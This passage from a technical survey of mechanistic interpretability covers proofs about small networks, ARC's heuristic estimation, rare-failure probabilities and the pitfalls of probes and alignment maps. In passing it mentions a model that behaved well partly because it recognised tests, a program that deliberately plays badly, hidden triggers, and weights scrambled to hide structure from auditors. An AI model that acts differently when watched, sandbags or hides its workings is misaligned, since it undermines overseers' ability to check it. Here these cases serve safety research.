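∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The network uses a few frequencies, and each neuron supplies the height of the curve at one value of φ.

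This allowed Yip and colleagues to bound the layer's error without running it on any inputs, in time at most proportional to the number of weights. For the four frequencies in their main network, they proved upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the average relative error, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel, but the researchers did not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently. Their result bounds only how well the layer approximates the area, not how often the network adds correctly.

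Some recent research gives up global guarantees to handle larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts with an observation about an attention head on one input to a pretrained transformer, then bounds that head's attention for every input in a small neighbourhood. In its opening example, two heads both seem to solve a task perfectly, but only the one with the smaller gradient shifts its attention to follow the relevant token when the input changes slightly. A researcher might remove that head because its smaller gradient makes it look less important. Removing it makes the model easier to attack, while removing the other head does not.

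### Extracting a program

Instead of using an explanation to write a proof about the network, we could turn the network into an ordinary program and verify that. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state, a short list of numbers that serves as memory. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

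1. Train the smallest network that does the task perfectly on test data.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and assign whole numbers or bits to them. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, they are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that describe how these numbers change, and write them as Python code.

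In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which represented the current digit and the carry. MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30 of the tasks from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved.

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program was 100% accurate, but this does not prove that the program and the network always agree. The benchmark used lists of 10 or 20 numbers, and the two could still differ on longer lists. Suppose a hidden state is off by 0.01, neighbouring clusters are 1 apart, and the error grows by 10% at each step. The error is still below 0.07 after 20 steps, but after 42 it exceeds 0.5 and the state is closer to the wrong cluster.

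To prove that the binary adder is equivalent to its program, a verifier could draw a small box around each of the four clusters. At each step the network reads two bits, which have four possible combinations. The verifier would have to show that from anywhere in a box, each combination takes the network into the box the program predicts. That is 16 small verification problems, plus a check of the starting state and the outputs. Together they would cover lists of any length by induction. Networks whose states represent arbitrary whole numbers have no finite list of boxes, so they would need a more general argument.

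Extracting programs from language models is harder because nobody has a complete description of the task. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) instead looks for programs for individual attention heads. Given examples of what a head attends to, a language model writes Python programs meant to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. The best programs could replace some heads without substantially changing the model's behaviour. The programs are approximations, so a proof about one would not automatically apply to the head it imitates.

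### Building the network around the program

One way to avoid proving equivalence is to put the program into the network and verify the result. Somani (2026) did this in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* with a model the size of GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. He used a model trained with simpler mathematical functions and removed its normalisation. This model predicts text slightly worse than the ordinary version, with a loss of 3.21 instead of 3.13. He then replaced the relevant attention with a program and extracted a circuit with three connections.

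Somani proved that this circuit chooses the right quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts, and that each connection is necessary for at least some of them. With so few prompts, anyone could check the answers by running the circuit. Somani also proved that changing every number in the final residual stream by up to 0.01 cannot alter the choice, which covers infinitely many cases. All the checks together took 67 seconds.

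The guarantee applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. It also covers only which of the two quotation marks scores higher, so it does not show that the model would produce either. The solver found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

In a smaller model, Somani found that installing a program does not ensure that the network relies on it. When he retrained the network afterwards, its behaviour recovered through paths that bypassed the program. In the larger model, he therefore froze all other parameters during the final adjustment. For the similar task of choosing between a closing square bracket and a closing curly one, small circuits were nearly right, but the only exact circuit he found kept all 144 attention heads.

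### What the savings include

The strongest evidence that understanding a network can reduce the total work comes from longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, which gives 64²⁰ (about 10³⁶) possible inputs. Brute force would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. They also reused the same strategies for all 151 networks of each size, so they did not have to reverse-engineer every network separately.

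However, the operation counts cover only checking. The sub-cubic proof relies on a table of how far below the maximum the other numbers must be. Checking the finished table takes little computation, but a straightforward search for it takes longer than running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Gross and colleagues expect that a better search would be easy to write. The counts also exclude the researchers' time, including the time spent devising 102 proof strategies for a network with 8,320 weights.

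The bounds also look weak when stated as failure rates. The four-number networks fail on 0.08% of inputs on average, but the cubic proof shows only that they fail on at most 4.7%. By the 3/n rule, 64 random tests without a failure would support the same limit with 95% confidence. Unlike random tests, the proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is certainly right, even if an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker would look among the remaining inputs, and proofs that need less computation leave more of those.

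These results contradict the claim that explaining a network can only move complexity, since a proof that takes minutes replaces a calculation nobody could finish. But the explanation helped most where it captured a simple pattern. Where it did not, the proofs had looser bounds or needed more computation. The tasks were also unusually well suited to proof, because "return the largest number" is already a complete specification.

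## Estimates deduced from the weights, without proof

The proofs about the network that finds the largest of four numbers became weak wherever they had to assume the worst about small errors with no known pattern. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported that research but concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the reasons. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Avoiding worst-case assumptions about these interactions would require proving that they have no pattern, and such proofs are extremely hard to find. For example, nobody has proved that about one in ten digits of π is a 0, although the digits look random.

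ARC's researchers instead assume there is no pattern until somebody points one out. They calculate a best guess on that assumption and revise it when they learn more.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such guesses. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate

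E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y],

where E stands for the average. Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. Roughly one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and infinitely many overall. The two are slightly related, because an odd x makes x + 2 odd too, and odd numbers are more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that the pairs go on forever.

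The same argument gives the wrong answer for x and x + 1. It again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability accounted only for bad luck, not for the risk that the argument left out something relevant.

The rule can replace a worst-case bound for a network with a typical value. For example, 32 errors of ±0.1 each typically add up to about 0.6, compared with 3.2 in the worst case. ARC used the rule to estimate the accuracy of the largest-of-four network, following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the bound from any proof that needed less computation than the cubic one.

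Interpretability researchers already rely on this kind of reasoning, usually without stating it. When they find strong weights from an "early curve" neuron to a "late curve" neuron, they conclude that the first drives the second. A proof would also have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron that cancels the effect. Researchers assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

Christiano and colleagues want to turn these habits into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. They list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, such as giving the same answer when someone repeats an argument, and know of no estimator that has them all. They do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose two hidden patterns change a score by +3 and −3. The default guess of 0 is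 right, but an estimator given an argument about only the first pattern would return 3.

### Deducing instead of sampling

A mechanistic estimate is a figure for a model's behaviour deduced from its weights, without proof and without extrapolating from samples. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how this differs from sampling with a function that takes n bits. A crude analysis of the function's structure suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs we try. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method may use the 100 results only for those inputs and would still estimate 0 for the rest, so its estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 when n is 20.

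In this case the sampling estimate is probably much better. ARC accepts this because it expects a function that always returns 1 to have a short explanation, and the mechanistic method can use that explanation to return 1. The strict rule is meant for models whose behaviour on tests poorly predicts their behaviour elsewhere, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well on tests partly because it recognised them. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and its researchers rely on shared judgement about which methods qualify.

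### Matching the accuracy of sampling

A mechanistic estimate comes without a guarantee, so ARC judges it mainly by its squared error for a given amount of computation, with random sampling as the baseline. If we average a model's output over 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, the variance of "right or wrong" is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. After 10,000 runs, the expected squared error is about 0.0000045, or a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well with the same computation.

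ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator that matches sampling at any budget, given suitable advice about the particular network. The advice can be about as long as the list of weights. To prevent the advice from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network and averages the error over them.

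Intuitively, a real deviation from the default guess must have a cause. Suppose a crude analysis gives a default guess that a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Sampling can detect this difference with about 10,000 runs. If the deviation arises because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the advice can be a description of this connection. If only ten of the input bits matter and the circuit returns 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the advice can be a list of those ten bits. The estimator can then check every combination, which takes fewer runs than sampling.

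ARC also proposes a stronger version of the conjecture, because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. In this version, a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds up the advice in about the time that training takes. This would roughly double the computation needed to produce a model.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, tracks how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for. Like other measures based on description length, it adds up bits, in this case the surprise of the explanation itself (everything that had to hold for no stated reason) and the surprise that remains once we have the explanation.

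ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always returns TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the result is as surprising as 256 coin flips that all come up heads. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries only about 0.415 bits of surprise (log₂(1/0.75)).

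| What the explanation points out | Bits spent on it | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation reveals that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. One of the two is always true, so the final OR always returns TRUE. The third row shows that a correct observation may barely lower the total until someone adds the next one.

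ARC says that we fully understand a trained model when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. By this standard, a lookup table can be a full explanation if, for example, the model has memorised unrelated birthdays and no shorter account exists.

### A network with ten weights

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, applies both yardsticks to trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC has studied longest are recurrent ones that read a list of numbers and return the position of the second-largest. The smallest of these reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden neurons.

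ARC built an ideal version by hand. After the first number, its neurons are p = ReLU(x₁) and q = ReLU(−x₁), so p − q always equals x₁. After the second number, they become

p′ = ReLU(x₂ − p + q) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and q′ = ReLU(p − q − x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, which equals x₂ − x₁, and the score for the second position is its negative. For the list (3, 5), the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

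The trained network's weights have the same signs, but their sizes are less regular. The gap between its two scores is a₂x₂ − a₁x₁, where a₁ and a₂ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. The active neurons change with the input, which divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, we can show that the answer is right just by knowing which of a₁ and a₂ is larger. For example, if x₂ is larger than x₁, both are positive and a₂ is larger than a₁, then a₂x₂ must be larger than a₁x₁.

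The other two wedges contain the line x₁ = x₂, where the correct answer changes. There the network is reliable only because a₁ and a₂ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. Its own dividing line is therefore very slightly tilted, and it makes mistakes only in the two slivers between that line and the correct one. Together, the slivers span an angle of about 1/2,048 radians out of a full circle of 2π. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate is

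1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The deduction took only a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for checking which of a₁ and a₂ is larger in each of the four easy wedges.
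- 22 bits for finding that a₁ and a₂ agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two.

The calculation was essentially exact, so almost nothing remains unexplained. ARC considers this a full understanding, since training probably needed a similar number of bits of optimisation to make a₁ and a₂ nearly equal. This judgement is plausible, but nobody has measured how many bits training supplied.

### From 32 parameters to 432

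Checking every region works only for very small networks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the checks would soon require more bits than the weights contain. For the next network, which has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. These estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network but is less sure than it was about the first.

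The next model that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so ARC looked for interpretable neurons instead of going through every combination.

One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. After (3, 5, 8), they hold about 5 and 3. Three others combine these values to find the maximum of the latest and earlier numbers, in some cases leaving out one particular number. This "leave-one-out" maximum equals the overall maximum unless the number left out is the largest, when it equals the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, although it needs 22 neurons.

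This would count as a successful explanation in many interpretability papers, but it does not give ARC an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. ARC also has no account of how the approximation errors add up. A description like "this neuron stores the maximum" might be nearly right for each neuron without showing whether the network is correct 95% or 80% of the time.

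ARC therefore posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so a method has to work on average over many copies of the network with slightly altered weights. ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

As far as researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have reported, nobody had matched sampling on the AlgZoo models by late 2026. Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC that summer, and in the discussion below his announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that explaining these models "would be a huge milestone for us". In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented matching sampling on them as a target that can be surprisingly hard to reach. ARC's blog had no solution in late September.

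One commenter on Christiano's post claims to have solved the 432-parameter network with a tool in a private repository, but nobody outside has confirmed this. The commenter's summary lists an accuracy of 0.953019 computed from the weights, and exactly the same figure from sampling. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because even with a million samples, a sampled accuracy would typically be off by about 0.0002, so an independent calculation should differ from it in the fourth decimal place. A match to six places suggests that both figures came from the same samples, unless the check used well over a hundred billion samples.

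### Networks before training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method describes each layer's activations by summary statistics, such as their averages, variances and correlations, and uses these to estimate the next layer's statistics. For example, if a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

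For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the method was often slower than sampling in running time. It also gets worse as networks get deeper.

More importantly, the method keeps only the simplest departures from a normal distribution. Training can create complicated relationships between many neurons at once, and the network may depend on them to work. ARC hopes that advice gathered during training will identify which of these relationships to track. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that trained networks are the ultimate goal and are "remarkably hard".

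### Failures too rare to sample

ARC wants such estimates mainly for failures that testing would miss. Suppose a separate catastrophe detector returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Its average result over all inputs is the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is one in a billion, a million tests will almost certainly find no catastrophes, and by the 3/n rule they cannot rule out a rate as high as 3 in a million.

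An estimate based on the model's structure could require far fewer samples than direct testing. In ARC's example, the catastrophe detector returns 1 only if three independent conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

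Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, which then cannot penalise it, but a mechanistic estimate might reflect how the disaster could happen.

Low-probability estimation needs a stricter test than squared error, though. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* uses a combination lock to show that always guessing zero scores extremely well on rare events. If the true probability is one in a million, a guess of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹². Sampling with 10,000 runs has an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁰, which is a hundred times worse, but the guess of zero gives no information about how rare the event is.

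The error in an estimate should be judged relative to the probability being estimated. On random networks, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events a hundred times rarer than one in N, where N is the number of samples that could be drawn with the same amount of computation. This is evidence that deduction can estimate the probability of rare events that sampling misses, but those networks had no learned behaviour, let alone a hidden trigger.

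### Wrong without warning

The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. For a service with ten million queries a day, the estimate implies one catastrophe in about 270 million years, but the service would have ten a day. The mistake can't be detected from the calculation, just as the argument about x and x + 1 didn't show that one of them is always even, whereas a weak proof would at least overstate the risk rather than understate it.

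The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that whenever an assumption fails, there is a reason, and that someone who knows the reason can correct the estimate. Even if this is true, somebody has to find the reason first. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the phenomena themselves, and about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice.

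The most important failures may be the hardest to explain. An explanation can account for a model's average performance while barely describing a plan that the model almost never acts on. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that the search for explanations would have to explain such scheming reliably without also working through countless irrelevant details, and sees no way to achieve this. One proposal in the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is to adjust a finished explanation to focus on the rare event.

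Someone could also hide the structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would not help. This is one reason ARC wants to record structure while training creates it. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have that record.

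The auditor would also have to trust the advice. ARC does not require the estimator to check whether its advice is true, because ARC expects checking to take far too much computation. A small program can reject every false step in a proof, however unreliable the source, but a mistake in the advice can make the estimate wrong. People can compare an estimator with sampling on common events, but for an event with a probability of one in a trillion they would have to assume that the estimator is still accurate.

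### An explanation nobody can read

ARC does not expect people to understand its explanations. They could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because only the estimator has to use them. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

In the discussion of his post, Christiano applied this to a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. The estimator would never report that the program is not trying. But its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever normally makes the program win.

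This avoids the objection that no person can hold a full explanation of a large model in mind, but it lets people learn only what they think to ask about. A researcher reading a circuit may notice something unexpected, such as a feature for deceiving the user. Someone using ARC's estimator would first have to describe the deception precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and would then receive a number.

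## How to measure the complexity of the interpreter

A fair measure of complexity has to include the interpreter, because a short explanation may save little work if it depends on a huge one that somebody has to build and trust. ARC's explanations could turn out to be as large as the networks they describe, and some tools that interpretability researchers already use are much larger.

### Counting parameters

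Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, with 49,152 units in each of the model's 12 layers. Each unit reads from its own layer and writes to that layer and every later one, so the transcoder needs 12 matrices for reading and 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 for writing. GPT-2 Small's residual stream is 768 numbers wide, so each matrix has 49,152 × 768 entries, and the transcoder has about 3.4 billion parameters in total. That is 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small's 124 million. The MLP layers that the transcoder imitates have only about 57 million.

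Even at this size, the transcoder imitates the model's MLP layers imperfectly. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%, which is apparently how often the model predicts the same next token when the transcoder replaces those layers.

But the parameter count is much larger than the amount anyone has to read. Only about 79 units are active at a time. Even if that means 79 in every layer, they have about 5.5 million weights in total, less than 0.2% of the transcoder. Researchers also train the dictionary only once and can then use it on any number of texts.

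### Description length

Description length accounts for both of these facts. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a model's activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the dictionary once. For each token, the sender lists the active units and their values, and the receiver adds up the corresponding directions. If the receiver needs the exact activations, the sender must also send the remaining error.

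Suppose a layer has 100 activations. At 8 bits per number, each direction in the dictionary takes 800 bits. We can then compare a small dictionary with a large one:

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 16 | 1,024 |
| Bits for the dictionary, sent once | 12,800 | 819,200 |
| Active units per token | 8 | 3 |
| Bits to name the active units | 8 × 4 = 32 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Bits for their values, at 6 each | 48 | 18 |
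| Bits for the remaining error | 20 | 20 |
| Total bits per token | 100 | 68 |

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the small dictionary gives a total of 112,800 bits and the large one 887,200. For a million tokens, the large dictionary gives the smaller total, about 69 million bits instead of 100 million. The totals are equal at 25,200 tokens, so which dictionary is simpler depends on how much text the explanation has to cover.

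Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate the bits per token for a real autoencoder as

L(B + log₂ D),

where L is the number of active units, B the number of bits per value and D the number of units in the dictionary. For one layer of GPT-2, with 65 active units out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. The dictionary itself takes about 134 million bits at the same precision, and the savings repay that after roughly 34,000 tokens.

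However, this estimate leaves out the autoencoder's error, which accounts for 7% of the variance in the activations. Suppose the error is unpredictable and spread evenly over the 768 numbers. The errors are then about a quarter as large as the activations, so each takes about 1.9 fewer bits than an activation to write down at the same precision. Sending them all takes roughly 3,900 bits and brings the total to 5,300, hardly less than the original 5,376. On these assumptions, almost all of the compression comes from discarding the error. That may be acceptable for a rough account of what the layer represents, but a proof would at least need a bound on the error.

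Description length also exposes explanations that are really lookup tables. The most extreme dictionary has a separate unit for every possible 128-token text, so only one unit is active for any given text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits per token for this case, but they multiply 7 by 1,999 where their formula adds them. The correct figure is about 2,006, which is less than sending the activations directly would take. But the dictionary would need about 10⁶⁰² units, and no amount of text could save enough bits to offset describing them.

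Researchers usually train autoencoders to keep few units active, but this does not always give the shortest description. Suppose a quarter of all sentences are in French and, independently, a quarter are questions. If we encode each unit separately, a dictionary with a "French" unit and a "question" unit needs 1.62 bits per sentence. A second dictionary, with separate units for French questions, other French sentences and other questions, has fewer active units on average (0.44 instead of 0.5) but needs 1.73 bits. If four-fifths of the French sentences were questions and the overall shares of French sentences and questions stayed the same, the second dictionary would need only 1.29 bits and would give the shorter description.

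Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this idea on images of handwritten digits, using autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had units that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with larger dictionaries and fewer active units had nearly memorised whole digits, while those with more active units used small fragments that were harder to interpret.

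They also require that people can understand each unit separately. Without this condition, a reader of a 25,000-unit dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of units.

For safety, description length has the same weakness as average reconstruction error, because both give little weight to rare events. In the example with 100 activations, including a direction for a hidden trigger adds 800 bits to the description. If the trigger occurs once in a million tokens and the direction saves 20 bits each time, it takes 40 million tokens to save those 800 bits. For any text with fewer tokens, the shortest description leaves the trigger out.

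### Which description should be short

An autoencoder describes a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. VPD, which splits weight matrices into simple parts, looks for a short description of the weights that matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that both are substitutes for what we want, a short description of the computation itself, including its nonlinear steps.

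Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version of this approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method measures the simplicity of each part by its rank, roughly the number of independent directions the part reads from or writes to.

Rank can be a poor guide to simplicity. A matrix that copies 768 numbers unchanged has the highest possible rank, 768, although "copy everything" describes it completely. A rank-one matrix counts as maximally simple even if it takes 1,536 irregular numbers to write down. VPD's penalty on frequently used parts corrects one of rank's failures, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

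### Probes that learn the task themselves

Even a short description can be wrong about the network. An interpreter flexible enough to fit almost any pattern will find one whether or not the network uses it. Researchers first encountered this problem with probes, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a probe is accurate, the network may have computed the property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the activations.

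Even simple probes can memorise labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. With 768 activations, it can fit any yes-or-no labels on 769 examples, even labels chosen by coin flips, unless the examples happen to line up in an unusual way.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking probes with control tasks. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If probes predict the random labels almost as well as the real ones, their accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

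A year later, Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length instead of accuracy. Suppose we want to send 1,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations. Sending the labels directly takes up to 1,000 bits. If a probe predicts them all perfectly, we can send a description of the probe instead. This saves very little if the description takes 950 bits, but if it takes only 50, the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations.

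In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write that the debate over how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity was never resolved. They argue that methods that intervene on the network have the same problem.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interchange interventions seem more reliable than probes because they test whether a stored value affects the output. But a value may be spread across many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the activations into new variables. They then swap one of these variables between two runs, translate the result back into activations and check whether the output matches the proposed algorithm's.

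Sutter and colleagues prove that if every reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the activations in each layer determine the input. Each layer must also be able to produce every output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof works because a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. The map can identify the two inputs in each swap from the activations, so it can translate the swap into activations that happen to produce the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

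Sutter and colleagues also tested this on the indirect-object task, in which a model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Their proposed algorithm stores whether the first or second name occurs again and answers with the other one. Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million had not. Nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

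The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, while the accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's performance. On a simpler task of judging whether items are equal, linear maps became less accurate in later layers, which could suggest where the network stores the relevant information. Nonlinear maps removed most of this difference between layers.

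These maps failed on the indirect-object task when the test sentences contained names missing from the training sentences. On the equality task, no map could make the network match an algorithm that begins by copying one of the inputs, possibly because the maps were too small. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it, and a map it does find may not work on new inputs.

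Many researchers allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this choice, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. However, smaller networks do, and researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find such cases.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also give false results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader kind of interpretability illusion, in which a map connects a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In its thought experiment, an unused neuron encodes whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, and another direction controls whether the model continues with "is" or "are". A map that links the two makes it look as if the model chooses "is" for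 men and "are" for women.

Sutter and colleagues then found the same spurious link in Pythia-1B, an unmodified language model. Their map was only slightly more flexible than the standard choice, a rotation. A rotation reads a value and writes its replacement along the same direction. Their map added a 2 × 2 matrix, which let it read along one direction and write along another.

The next example is more worrying because a benchmark had proposed it as something a model might really compute. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add to 11, so a 1 carries to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of such problems. If we could find where it stores the carry, we could swap in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a place, but the slightly more flexible maps made swaps like this work.

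Ablating the two directions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss. But the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

### Testing the interpreter

Researchers can test an interpreter with a control task, which checks whether it finds something that should not be there, such as a link between gender and verb form. A method that finds this link could find other false links too. Researchers can apply the same test to a probe by shuffling its labels.

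Researchers can also run the interpreter on a random network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automated tools rated the resulting units about as interpretable as those from trained models, and the reconstruction scores were also similar. A readable unit may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned.

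In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the interpreter. In some autoencoders they froze either the units' directions or their activation patterns at random values. In others they let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few units (0.69 versus 0.72) and on making targeted edits (0.73 versus 0.72). The directions that could move were not entirely random, because each could turn by up to 37°. Still, the scores are so close that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features.

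The more free parameters the interpreter has, the more evidence we need. We can write 2ᵏ different maps in k bits. If n yes-or-no results were all coin flips, the chance that at least one of these maps fits them all would be at most 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ. Choosing two directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations takes 8,192 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 8 bits each. With fewer than 65,536 results, we cannot use this bound to rule out that a perfect fit is a coincidence.

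Fresh tests are more informative once the map is fixed. A map that gives the right result half the time by chance would pass 20 fresh tests in a row only about one time in a million. But parasite features can pass fresh tests, and the nonlinear maps failed only when the names changed. The new tests therefore need to differ from the training examples in ways that should not matter if the explanation is right.

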